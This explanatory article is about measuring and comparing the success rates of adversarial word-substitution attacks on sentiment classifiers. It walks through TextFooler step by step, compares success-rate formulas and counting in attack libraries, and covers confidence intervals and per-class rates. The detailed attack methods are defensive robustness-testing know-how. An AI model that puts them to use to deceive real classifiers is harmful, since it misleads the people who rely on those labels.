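# Measuring and comparing the success rates of adversarial text attacks on sentiment classifiers

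## Sentiment classifiers and how an attack on one works

Sentiment analysis automatically sorts opinionated text by the attitude it expresses, usually into positive and negative. Companies use it on more text than their staff could read. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks* (Vázquez-Hernández, Morales-Rosales and colleagues, 2024) lists social media monitoring, customer support and customer feedback among its popular uses. In an adversarial text attack, the attacker changes a review slightly so that the system mislabels it but a person still understands it as the reviewer meant it. Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the percentage of attacked reviews whose label the attack flips.

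The idea of adversarial attacks came from image recognition, where Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to pixels too small for people to notice could make a classifier go wrong. Vázquez-Hernández and colleagues point out that text is different because words are discrete, a reader can see a changed word, and a single swap can reverse a sentence's meaning. An attack on a sentiment classifier therefore always involves a trade-off between success and damage to the text, so a success rate means little unless we know how much damage the attacker allowed.

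### What the classifier takes in and gives out

A binary sentiment classifier takes a text and outputs two scores, one for positive and one for negative, which add up to one. The label is the class with the higher score. Some systems return only the label. Developers train the classifier on reviews with known labels and measure its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test reviews it labels correctly.

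An attack targets one particular trained version of a classifier. Three designs are common targets: WordCNN, a convolutional network that responds to short runs of words; WordLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text word by word; and BERT, a much larger network that developers first train on general text and then fine-tune on reviews. Newer studies add large language models such as Qwen and Gemma. These models sometimes refuse to answer, which leaves no label for the attack to change, and *PivotAttack* (2026) excludes those inputs from its evaluation.

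Four collections of English reviews turn up again and again as test sets.

| Test set | One item | Average length | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | a whole film review | 215 words | 25,000 training, 25,000 test |
| Yelp Polarity | a whole Yelp review | 152 words | 560,000 training, 38,000 test |
| MR | usually one sentence from a film review | 20 words | 8,530 training, 1,066 validation, 1,066 test |
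| SST-2 | one sentence from a film review | 19 words | 67,349 training, 872 development, 1,821 test |

The average length for SST-2 comes from *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), and the other three averages come from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). Length matters because one changed word is 5% of an average MR sentence, whereas ten changed words are under 5% of an average IMDB review.

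The labels also have different origins. For IMDB, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, labelled reviews using the reviewer's own rating. They counted 4 out of 10 or lower as negative and 7 or higher as positive, and left out everything in between. They also used different films for training and testing, so that a classifier could not score well by memorising character names. Yelp labels also come from star ratings, but accounts of them differ. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015), which introduced the set, gives one and two stars as negative and three and four as positive, while Jin and colleagues give four and five as positive. If the set includes three-star reviews, some of the "positive" texts are lukewarm, and an attack can probably change their classification easily.

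In MR (movie reviews), a snippet can carry a label that its own words do not support. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, collected the snippets from Rotten Tomatoes and gave each one the label of the full review it came from. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"* shows, among the positive items, a sentence about something that "never took off and always seemed static". It makes no sense to ask whether an altered version of that sentence still reads as positive, because the original does not.

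SST-2 avoids the problem because its labels are human judgements of the sentences themselves, as Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) explain in *GLUE*, the benchmark suite through which most people encounter it. However, SST-2 is not independent of MR. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014) describes the underlying treebank as an extension of MR with new labels, and SST-2 as the two-way version without the neutral items. GLUE also withholds the true labels of its test sentences, which are needed to calculate an attack success rate, so anyone working from the GLUE release has to use the 872 development sentences. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that these are split almost evenly between the classes, at 49.1% and 50.9%.

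### What counts as an adversarial review

Let x be a review, y its true label and F(x) the label that the target assigns. Suppose the target gets the review right, so that F(x) = y. An altered version x′ is an adversarial review if it meets three conditions:

1. F(x′) ≠ y: the target now gives the wrong label.
2. Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε: the two versions are at least as similar as some fixed threshold ε.
3. A human reader still assigns the label y to x′.

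Published definitions vary in small ways. The formula in Jin and colleagues requires only that the label change, F(x′) ≠ F(x). Read literally, it would count an attack as successful if the target misclassified the original review and classified the altered one correctly. Requiring F(x) = y at the start excludes such cases. Vázquez-Hernández and colleagues also distinguish untargeted attacks, which aim at any wrong label, from targeted ones, which aim at a chosen label. The two are the same when there are only two labels.

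An example from MR meets all three conditions. The original negative sentence is "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Jin and colleagues replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed a WordLSTM's prediction to positive. A reader would still read the sentence as negative.

Only people can check condition 3, and no attack can consult a person at every step, so attacks use the similarity score instead. It is usually the cosine between two vectors from a sentence encoder, a network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Changing "a wonderful film" to "a dreadful film" in a long review may barely move the score, since everything else is identical, yet the target would be right to change its prediction. *Reevaluating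 Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats similarity as one of several constraints an attacker may impose. Others concern grammar, the number of characters changed, and whether the text looks tampered with.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has access to the target's parameters and gradients, so it can compute which words most affect the prediction. A score-based black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the target's scores. A label-only black-box attacker sees only the predicted label, positive or negative, so it cannot tell whether a change has brought the target closer to a mistake. Many papers call the last two settings soft-label and hard-label.

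In one usage, a grey-box attacker has full access to the target while training a text generator and none when using it. Vázquez-Hernández and colleagues instead use the term for someone who knows the training data and the general structure of the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial reviews on a source model, a classifier under the attacker's own control, and then tries them on a different target. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes a transfer attack tested on commercial services as well as laboratory classifiers.

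Some experiments mix these settings. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses label-only methods as baselines and adds white-box and score-based ones for a fuller comparison. Any gap between baselines from different settings reflects what the attacker could see as well as how good the method is.

### TextFooler, step by step

Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, a score-based black-box attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. It is simple enough to follow by hand, and later studies have used it often.

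The attack begins by ranking the words. It deletes each word w in turn, submits the shortened review, and records how far the score for the true label falls:

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

Here F_y is the target's score for label y. If deleting the word flips the label, the formula adds the rise in the new label's score. With two labels, that rise equals the fall in the original label's score, so the word's importance doubles. The attack then excludes stop words such as "the" and "when" to protect the grammar, and sorts the remaining words from most to least important.

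Next it works down the list, gathering up to 50 candidates for each word from a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. It keeps only candidates whose cosine similarity to the original word exceeds a threshold δ, which Jin and colleagues set at 0.7. It discards those with a different part of speech and those that push the similarity of the whole sentence below ε, then checks the target's scores for the remaining candidates. If any flip the label, the attack picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that lowers the true label's score the most, provided one lowers it, and moves to the next word. If the words run out before the label flips, the attack fails and returns nothing.

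In an invented example, the review "A slow start, but a moving and funny film" has a true label of positive, and the target gives it a positive score of 0.88.

| Word deleted | Positive score without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| funny | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| but | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| film | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| start | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| slow | 0.94 | −0.06 |

The remaining words, "a" (twice) and "and", hardly matter. The attack skips them and "but" because they are stop words, so it starts with "moving". Suppose the candidates are "touching", "poignant", "stirring", "shifting" and "relocation". The part-of-speech filter removes "relocation" because it is a noun. With ε at 0.80, the sentence filter removes "shifting", which scores 0.74. The positive score is 0.84 with "touching", 0.79 with "poignant" and 0.64 with "stirring". All three are above 0.5, so the label is still positive.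 The attack keeps "stirring", which gives the lowest score, and goes on to "funny".

| Replacement for "funny" | Similarity to the original review | Positive score |
|---|---|---|
| amusing | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| comical | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| laughable | 0.82 | 0.21 |

Both "comical" and "laughable" flip the label. The attack uses "comical" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, and the result is "A slow start, but a stirring and comical film". A person would still call that a favourable review. The attack changes two of the nine words and uses 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and six for the candidates that passed both filters.

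If "comical" had scored 0.52, the attack would have returned "a stirring and laughable film". That version passes the similarity threshold and changes the target's prediction, so an automatic count would include it as a success, even though many readers would take it as an insult.

Real attacks are on a similar scale. Jin and colleagues' attack on a WordLSTM reduced its accuracy on MR from 80.7% to 3.1%, changing 14.9% of the words and using 126 queries per sentence on average.

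### Settings that move the success rate

Most of the numbers in this procedure are choices, and several greatly affect the result. In the invented example, raising ε from 0.80 to 0.90 would rule out every replacement for "funny". The attack would have to try replacing "film", "start" and "slow" instead, and would probably fail.

Morris and colleagues ran this kind of test on real data. They kept TextFooler's search, raised the word threshold to 0.9 and the sentence threshold to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. Against BERT on MR, the success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. When they lifted the new restrictions one at a time, the rate rose to 52.9% without the word threshold, 28.7% without the sentence threshold, and only 11.6% without the grammar check. The word threshold, which sets how close a synonym has to be, therefore had the largest effect of the three, so it matters that sources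 disagree about its value in the original attack. Jin and colleagues report 0.7, while Morris and colleagues report 0.5.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* is also ambiguous about what the sentence filter compares. Its text describes comparing each candidate with the original review, but its pseudocode compares it with the version altered so far. Under the pseudocode, a review can drift away from the original in small steps that each pass the filter. An attack implemented from the pseudocode may well have a higher success rate than one implemented from the text.

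Like a looser threshold, a larger number of candidates makes a flip more likely. Fifty synonyms offer more chances than ten, and the extra ones are further from the original word. The ranking of words also matters. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random and changed the same proportion of them, BERT still labelled 68.3% of MR sentences correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

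The stopping rule determines when an attack on a review counts as a failure. TextFooler fails only when it has no words left to replace, so a limit on changed words or queries would turn some of its late successes into failures. It also never reverses a substitution. Morris and colleagues replaced this greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which generates many altered versions of the review and recombines them, while keeping TextFooler's constraints. The success rate against BERT on MR rose from 91.1% to 95.0%, but the average number of queries rose from 77 to 3,226.

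### Who uses the rates

Researchers use success rates to show that a new attack beats earlier ones, and they normally report the perturbed-word rate and the query count as well. A higher success rate can come with many more changed words. The attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) cut the accuracy of a WordCNN from 76.8% to 5.8%, well below what two rival attacks achieved, but it changed 21% of the words, compared with 13 to 14% for the rivals. The paper recommends the attack for exposing as much weakness as possible when fidelity to the original text matters less.

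To test a countermeasure, defenders run the same attack before and after applying it. When Jin and colleagues added adversarial reviews to BERT's training data, its accuracy under attack on MR rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues tried a very similar method, averaged the results over five training runs, and found no significant change in robustness, so the benefit remains uncertain.

A company buying a classifier needs to know something more practical, such as how often a seller could alter complaints so that the classifier labels them as praise. It can rely on a published success rate for this only if the rate was measured on the version the company will run, with reviews like those its customers write and the access a real attacker would have.

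## Calculating the success rate from counts

A buyer who reads that an attack succeeds 80% of the time needs to know how that rate was calculated. Papers divide different counts by different totals, so the same run of an attack can be reported as 72%, 80% or 82%.

### The formulas in use

Suppose a test set has N = 1,000 reviews and the target labels C = 900 of them correctly, for a clean accuracy of 90%. The attack skips the 100 reviews that the target already mislabels. It flips the target's prediction on S = 720 of the other 900 and fails on 180. The target now labels only those 180 correctly, so its after-attack accuracy is 180/1,000, or 18%.

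| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips over correctly labelled reviews, S / C | 720 / 900 | 80% |
| Flips over all reviews, S / N | 720 / 1,000 | 72% |
| Errors over all reviews after the attack, (N − C + S) / N | 820 / 1,000 | 82% |
| Clean accuracy minus after-attack accuracy | 90 − 18 | 72 points |
| The same difference divided by clean accuracy | (90 − 18) / 90 | 80% |

The last two rows are the same rates as the first two, calculated from accuracies. Subtracting accuracy under attack from clean accuracy cancels the reviews that the target misclassified before the attack, which leaves S / N. Dividing that difference by clean accuracy gives S / C. This works only if both accuracies are measured on the same reviews.

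S / C is the usual meaning of attack success rate, and it is the best measure of what the attack did. An attack that changes nothing scores 0% on it. The same attack scores 10% on the error formula, which counts the target's own mistakes as successes. S / N understates the attack, since even one that flips every review it tries cannot score above 90%. The gaps between the three measures grow as the target's clean accuracy falls. With a clean accuracy of 70% and the same 80% success on correctly labelled reviews, S / N falls to 56% and the error formula rises to 86%.

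*LimeAttack* (2023), which describes a label-only attack, defines the success rate with the error formula. If its dataset held only correctly labelled texts, the result would equal S / C. If not, it would correspond to the 82% in the example. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) divides successes by the "total number of attacks", and *GenFighter* (2024) divides them by the number of "attempted texts". Both phrases leave unclear whether a review that the target already mislabels counts as an attempt. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) uses the percentage of adversarial examples that fool the target. That percentage would always be 100 if an altered review had to fool the target to count as an adversarial example, so the term presumably covers failed alterations too.

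After-attack accuracy also has two versions. HEART's *Glossary*, part of the documentation for a robustness-testing library, uses "robust accuracy" for the share of all samples still classified correctly after the attack and "adversarial accuracy" for the share of initially correct samples that are still classified correctly after it. In the example, these are 18% and 20%.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) trained one LSTM on 3,000 unaltered SST-2 sentences and another on sentences altered by TextFooler. They then attacked both by introducing typing errors. The success rates below are calculated from the two models' accuracies.

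| Training | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Success rate, S / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.30% | 59.01% | 23.7% |
| On TextFooler's alterations | 61.85% | 52.60% | 15.0% |

The second version is harder to attack as measured by success rate, but it makes so many mistakes on unaltered text that it still labels fewer sentences correctly under attack than the first. The first is the better choice for anyone who only wants correct labels.

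### Recovering the formula from a paper's tables

If a paper reports accuracy before and after an attack as well as a success rate, readers can work out which formula produced the rate. Jin and colleagues report a 99.7% success rate for TextFooler against a WordLSTM on IMDB, which they describe as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of adversarial examples. Accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3%, and both (89.8 − 0.3) / 89.8 and the error formula, 100 − 0.3, give 99.7%. The two formulas give different results for two other rows in their comparison with earlier attacks.

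| Test set and target | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | S / C | Error formula | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, WordLSTM | 89.8 | 0.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Yelp, WordLSTM | 96.0 | 2.1 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.8 |
| SNLI, InferSent | 84.3 | 3.5 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 95.8 |

SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and InferSent is a classifier for that task. Although the task isn't sentiment classification, this case shows most clearly which denominator Jin and colleagues used, because its clean accuracy is the furthest from 100%. They evidently divided by the number of correctly labelled texts.

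*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) defines the success rate of a label-only attack as the difference between accuracy before and after the attack, but the published figures are that difference divided by the original accuracy. Against a WordCNN on MR, accuracy fell from 78% to 18.9%, a difference of 59.1 points, but the reported success rate is 75.8%. The paper's main claim, that the success rate is above 50% for every target, depends on this division. BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 90.4% to 42.3%, so the success rate is 53.2% with the division and 48.1 points without it. When Saxena used a stricter part-of-speech filter, the rate against BERT was 49.2% even with the division.

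This kind of check can go wrong if the two accuracies come from different reviews. Jin and colleagues give the WordLSTM's clean accuracy on IMDB as 91.2% on the full test set and 89.8% on the 1,000 reviews sampled for the attack. The difference hardly affects the success rate here, because the attack flipped nearly every correct prediction, but it matters more when an attack is weak. Suppose the target scores 91% on the full test set, 88% on the sample, and 60% on the sample after the attack. The correct success rate is (88 − 60) / 88, or 31.8%, but using the clean accuracy from the full set would give 34.1%. *GenFighter* calculates clean accuracy on the entire test set, so its readers should check which texts the attacks covered before combining the figures.

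Clean accuracy can also reveal differences between experiments that seem alike. Saxena attacked the models that Jin and colleagues had released, using the same 1,000 examples. Saxena's clean accuracies on MR match theirs exactly for the WordCNN and WordLSTM, but BERT's is 90.4% instead of 86.0%, a difference of 44 sentences. The same model should give the same labels to the same text, so something must have changed, perhaps the preparation of the text or the version of BERT. The two attacks on BERT are therefore not strictly comparable.

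### How TextAttack and OpenAttack count

Many researchers run attacks through a software library that calculates the success rate for them. TextAttack, one of the best known, counts an attack as successful when the target no longer predicts the correct label. It does not attack reviews that the target misclassifies at the start, and records them as skipped.

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* works through a run of DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, against an LSTM trained on MR. The LSTM mislabelled 43 of the 200 original texts, so TextAttack skipped those and attacked the other 157. DeepWordBug changed the LSTM's prediction on 128 and failed on 29. The success rate is 128 / 157, or 81.5%, and the after-attack accuracy is 29 / 200, or 14.5%. The page also gives the average number of changed words and queries for "the 157 successful attacks", where 157 is presumably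 a mistake for 128.

OpenAttack, another library, has no category for skipped reviews. Its evaluation code counts a success whenever the attack returns an altered text, and divides the successes by the number of texts in the dataset. It never compares the target's first prediction with the true label, so the result depends on whether the researcher first removed the reviews that the target misclassifies and, if not, on how the attack handles them.

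| What happens to the 100 mislabelled reviews | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher removes them first | 720 / 900 | 80% |
| The attack returns nothing for them | 720 / 1,000 | 72% |
| The attack returns all of them as successes | 820 / 1,000 | 82% |
| The attack changes 90 of them to the correct label | 810 / 1,000 | 81% |

The last case can arise if the attack requires only that the label change, as the formula in Jin and colleagues does. A paper that names OpenAttack as its software should therefore also state whether its dataset was filtered.

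TextAttack's settings also affect the count. TextAttack's *Attacker API Reference* states that the library attacks only ten texts by default, in dataset order. If the dataset lists all the reviews of one class first, a short run will test only that class, and success rates can differ considerably between positive and negative reviews. Another setting replaces each skipped text with a new one until the attack has tried the requested number. At the LSTM's clean accuracy of 78.5%, attacking 200 texts would require drawing about 255. A third setting continues the run until it has produced a chosen number of successes, such as 500. Calculating the success rate then also requires the number of failed attempts.

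### Timeouts, crashes and long reviews

Both libraries let the researcher limit how many queries an attack may make on each review. TextAttack's *Attacker Class*, the code that runs the attacks, has no separate category for reviews that reach the limit, so it counts a review as an ordinary failure if its label has not changed by then. OpenAttack has a similar limit on calls to the target classifier. It reports how many reviews exceeded the limit, but keeps them in the denominator of the success rate.

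Neither of these settings limits running time, so a researcher who stops slow attacks by hand has to decide how to count them. Suppose that 100 of the 180 failures in the example were attacks that the researcher stopped after an hour. The success rate is 80% if the researcher counts them as failures, but 720 / 800, or 90%, if the researcher leaves them out. Leaving out all the failures would raise the rate to 100%. This could easily happen by accident, because TextFooler returns nothing when it fails, so a file of its outputs contains only successes.

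An attack that crashes can also be either counted in the total or left out. In TextAttack, an error stops the run, so it cannot silently shrink the total. The attack-testing tool in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, excludes errors from the total and reports the exclusion. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* shows a run of six attacks in which three succeeded, two failed and one ended in an error. The tool gives the success rate as 60%, three out of five, and notes that it excluded one attack. Counting the error as a failure would give 50%. Either choice is defensible, and the note lets the reader calculate the other figure.

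Researchers sometimes also drop long reviews, either to save time or because the target model limits input length, and this can raise or lower the success rate. Long reviews give an attack more words to change, which should make them easier to flip, but they also take more queries. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues needed 1,134 queries per review on IMDB and 166 per sentence on MR. Suppose 200 of the 900 attacked reviews are long. If the attack flips 180 of them, dropping the long reviews lowers the rate from 80% to 540 / 700, or 77.1%. If it flips only 100 because of a query limit, dropping them raises the rate to 620 / 700, or 88.6%.

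Even the standard practice of attacking only correctly labelled reviews is a kind of selection. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) warns that it may bias the assessment. One reason is that each classifier gets different reviews right. A weak classifier may get only the plainly worded ones right, so it is never attacked on the harder reviews, while a strong classifier is.

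### The margin of error

A success rate measured on a sample is an estimate of the rate on all similar reviews. If the attack flips a share p of n attacked reviews, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If researchers kept drawing new samples and calculating a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a success rate of p = 0.8, the margin is 2.6 percentage points either way with n = 900 reviews and about 8 points with n = 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews.

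The n in the formula is the number of reviews attacked, which may be well below the number drawn. TextAttack's worked example drew 200 texts but attacked only 157, so its 81.5% success rate has a margin of about 6 points. The error formula and S / N divide by all the reviews, so for those n is the full 200.

The simple margin works badly for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%. Eight successes in ten attempts, the number that TextAttack tries by default, would give an interval from 55% to 105%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

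(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For eight successes in ten attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%, which is nearly useless because it is so wide, though it stays below 100%. For TextFooler's 99.7% on IMDB (895 flips in 898 reviews), the interval runs from 99.0% to 99.9%.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) gives a Wilson interval for each success rate from its English-language experiments. The attacks were questions designed to make a language model depart from a source text, so the rates themselves do not apply to sentiment classifiers. For questions with a false premise, the rate against one model was 7.60%, with an interval from 6.82% to 8.46%. The interval extends slightly further above the rate than below it, as it should for a rate close to zero.

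These formulas assume that the attempts are independent. Alotaibi and colleagues based the interval for each type of question on 4,000 attempts, but these came from eight attacking models working from the same 500 passages. If some passages are easier to exploit than others, the 4,000 outcomes contain less information than outcomes from 4,000 separate passages would, and the intervals are probably too narrow.

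### Random seeds and retrained targets

The margin of error covers chance in which reviews were sampled, but not randomness in the attack or in the target's training. A genetic attack makes random choices as it recombines altered reviews, so a second run may flip a different set. A neural classifier usually starts training from random weights and processes its training examples in random order, so two versions trained on the same data can have almost the same clean accuracy but differ in which reviews an attack can flip.

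Software generates these random choices from a starting number called a seed, which TextAttack sets to 765 unless the user changes it. Using the same seed makes a run easier to reproduce, but the researcher has to change it to see how much the success rate varies. To learn about a type of classifier rather than one trained copy, the researcher also has to retrain the target.

Suppose a researcher trains a WordCNN five times and attacks each version on the same test reviews, with success rates of 76%, 79%, 80%, 82% and 83%. The mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 2.7 points. The 95% margin for the mean is 2.776 × 2.7 / √5, or about 3.4 points. The multiplier 2.776 comes from the t-distribution and replaces 1.96 because there are only five runs. This margin reflects how much the result varies with retraining when the test reviews stay the same, while the earlier margin of 2.6 points reflects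 how much it would vary if one trained version were tested on other reviews.

The five versions contain only about 900 different reviews, and a review that is easy to flip in one version is likely to be easy to flip in the others. It would therefore be a mistake to add up the outcomes from all five and treat them as about 4,500 separate reviews. The resulting margin of 1.2 points would be too small.

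Morris and colleagues plotted 95% intervals over five training runs when they measured how extra training data affected a WordCNN's clean accuracy on MR. They gave no intervals for the accuracies under attack in the same paper, so some of the smaller differences between those accuracies may be due to chance.

### Comparing two attacks on the same reviews

Researchers mostly want to know whether one attack beats another, and the difference in success rate is often small. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* reports that its attack uses at least 33% fewer queries than TextFooler, with a loss of less than 2.0% in success rate. With 900 reviews in each of two separate samples and success rates near 80%, the margin of error for the difference is about 3.7 points, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

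Running both attacks on the same reviews against the same target makes the comparison more precise, because both attacks then get the same mix of reviews that are easy and hard to flip. A test for two independent samples does not account for this pairing and usually overstates the uncertainty. McNemar's test accounts for it by using only the reviews on which the attacks had different results.

In another invented example, attack A flips 720 of 900 reviews (80%) and attack B flips 693 (77%).

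| | B flips the label | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flips the label | 660 | 60 | 720 |
| A fails | 33 | 147 | 180 |
| Total | 693 | 207 | 900 |

The 660 reviews that both attacks flipped and the 147 that neither did cannot show which is better. That leaves 93 reviews. If the attacks were equally good, each should win about half of them, but A won 60 and B won 33. McNemar's statistic is

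(60 − 33)² / (60 + 33) = 7.84

If the attacks were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a value of 7.84 or more about 0.5% of the time, so A is very probably better on reviews like these. Its advantage is 3.0 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.1 points. A test for independent samples, using only the success rates of 80% and 77%, would give a probability of about 12% and show no clear difference.

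When the attacks disagree on fewer than about 25 reviews, the approximation behind the 3.84 threshold becomes unreliable. An exact version of the test treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

With three or more attacks, a researcher can begin with Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to several sets of paired results, and then compare the attacks two at a time. Because each extra comparison increases the chance of a false positive, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Three attacks make three pairs, so the p-value for each pair must be below about 1.7%. Alotaibi and colleagues followed this procedure for their three types of question and found a significant difference between every pair.

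Readers can rarely run these tests because papers usually report only the totals, and many different tables have totals of 720 and 693. If the attacks had disagreed on 293 reviews instead of 93, with only A succeeding on 160 and only B on 133, the success rates would be the same, but McNemar's statistic would be 2.49 and the difference could well be due to chance. To make the test possible, researchers would need to publish each review's true label, the target's first prediction, and whether each attack flipped that prediction, failed or ran out of queries. Readers could also use this data to recalculate the success rate by any of the formulas and check which flips were valid.

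## Success on positive and on negative reviews

If researchers published each review's true label, readers could also calculate a separate success rate for each class. An attack may succeed much more often on negative reviews than on positive ones, and an overall rate would not show the difference.

Suppose the 1,000 test reviews in the earlier example are half positive and half negative. The target correctly labels 440 of the positive reviews and 460 of the negative ones, and the attack tries to flip these 900.

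| True label | Attacked | Flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 440 | 300 | 68.2% |
| Negative | 460 | 420 | 91.3% |
| Both | 900 | 720 | 80.0% |

The 23-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. That margin comes from the formula for independent samples. McNemar's test does not apply because the two classes contain different reviews.

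### The overall rate as a weighted average

Let r₊ and r₋ be the success rates on positive and negative reviews, and let C₊ and C₋ be the numbers of reviews in each class that the target first labels correctly. With C = C₊ + C₋, the overall success rate is

(C₊ / C) × r₊ + (C₋ / C) × r₋

The two weights in the example are nearly equal, at 49% and 51%. If four in five of the attacked reviews were positive, the same attack on the same target would succeed 0.8 × 68.2 + 0.2 × 91.3 = 72.8% of the time. If four in five were negative, it would succeed 86.7% of the time.

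The weights can reverse a comparison between two targets. Suppose that a second target correctly labels 480 of the positive reviews but only 320 of the negative ones, and the attack flips 336 of those positive reviews and 294 of those negative ones. The success rates are 70.0% on positive reviews and 91.9% on negative reviews, both higher than against the first target. Yet the overall rate is 630 / 800, or 78.8%, which is lower than against the first target. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because the second target mislabels many negative reviews before the attack, so the negative reviews, which are easier to flip, have less weight in the overall rate.

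The unweighted average of the success rates on positive and negative reviews, (r₊ + r₋) / 2, does not depend on the mix of reviews. It is 79.7% for the first target and 80.9% for the second. The worst-class rate is the lower of the two rates, which is 68.2% for the first target. It helps identify attacks that work in only one direction, because their worst-class rate is close to zero even if their average looks reasonable. The higher rate matters more for defending the classifier, because it shows which class is more vulnerable.

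### A generator that attacked in one direction

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, describe an attack that almost always failed on one class, though this was not visible in the overall figure. They used Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Positive reviews outnumbered negative ones, so they discarded positive reviews until the classes were equal. An overall rate measured on this balanced set might not hold for Yelp as a whole.

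The target was an LSTM with 96.8% clean accuracy on the test set. The grey-box attack was an autoencoder, a network that takes in a review and writes it out again. It was trained to reproduce the review's words and meaning while lowering the probability that the target assigns to the true label.

On the development set, the first version of this generator left the target with an accuracy of 66.0%. The target still labelled 99.8% of the positive reviews correctly but only 28.4% of the negative ones, a difference that the overall figure does not show. Xu and colleagues do not give clean accuracy by class. If it was about 96.8% for negative reviews, the success rate on them was about 71%, while the success rate on positive reviews was close to zero.

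They suggest that the generator learned to add positive words to every review, which is easier than learning which way to move each one. Positive reviews then stay positive, so attacks on them fail, but the gains on negative reviews are large enough to make up for it. The generator could equally well have learned to add negative words instead.

To prevent it, they changed the part of the training objective that rewards fooling the target. They calculated this loss separately for positive and negative reviews in each batch and used only the larger of the two:

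L_adv = max(L_positive, L_negative)

Each loss is the logarithm of the probability that the target assigns to the true label, so a higher value means a less successful attack. If the loss is −0.01 for positive reviews and −1.50 for negative ones, the maximum is −0.01, and the generator can reduce it only by getting better at attacking positive reviews.

With this balanced loss, accuracy was 72.3% on positive reviews and 78.8% on negative ones. Xu and colleagues also tried three other changes. Label smoothing trains the generator to cause a less confident wrong prediction. Counter-fitted word vectors keep words with opposite meanings apart. A copy mechanism keeps most words unchanged, so the generator replaces only those that most affect the classifier's prediction. Two annotators then read a small sample of the altered reviews from each version except the first.

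| Generator | Accuracy, all | Positive | Negative | Annotators saw the original sentiment | Annotators could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 66.0% | 99.8% | 28.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Balanced loss | 75.6% | 72.3% | 78.8% | 12% | 80% |
| Label smoothing | 74.3% | 77.8% | 70.4% | 46% | 44% |
| Label smoothing, counter-fitted vectors | 76.6% | 66.5% | 86.7% | 64% | 28% |
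| The same with copying | 77.4% | 70.9% | 83.8% | 68% | 30% |

The overall success rate for the first version, 66.0%, is slightly higher than the class figures suggest. With equal classes it should be 64.1%, the average of 99.8% and 28.4%. It would be 66.0% if positive reviews made up 52.7% of the set. The figures for label smoothing imply the same share, but the other three rows fit an even split. Xu and colleagues may have evaluated two of the generators on a slightly different set of reviews, or the table may contain an error. Either way, the two-point discrepancy matters little compared with the 71-point gap between the classes.

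The balanced loss fixed the imbalance, but the resulting text was poor. Annotators recognised the original sentiment in only 12% of the altered reviews, and in 80% they could not tell what the sentiment was. Equal success in both directions is worth little if readers can no longer tell what the reviewer thought. It is unclear whether the balanced loss caused this problem, because there are no comparable figures for the first version. Successful examples from the balanced generator were closer to the originals on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, scoring 65.9 compared with 55.3. Label smoothing gave a fairly even result without the balanced loss, and Xu and colleagues found little benefit from combining the two.

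Xu and colleagues report a similar imbalance in FGSM and DeepFool, two white-box methods from image recognition, but give no figures for either. FGSM moves the whole input a small step in the direction that increases the target classifier's error, and DeepFool looks for the shortest path across the boundary between two classes. To use either on text, an attacker has to convert the altered word vectors back into real words.

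### Universal triggers

A universal trigger is a fixed phrase that an attacker adds to any review, usually at the beginning. The same phrase cannot push positive reviews towards negative and negative reviews towards positive, so researchers look for a separate trigger for each direction. They therefore routinely report results by class, which few other studies do.

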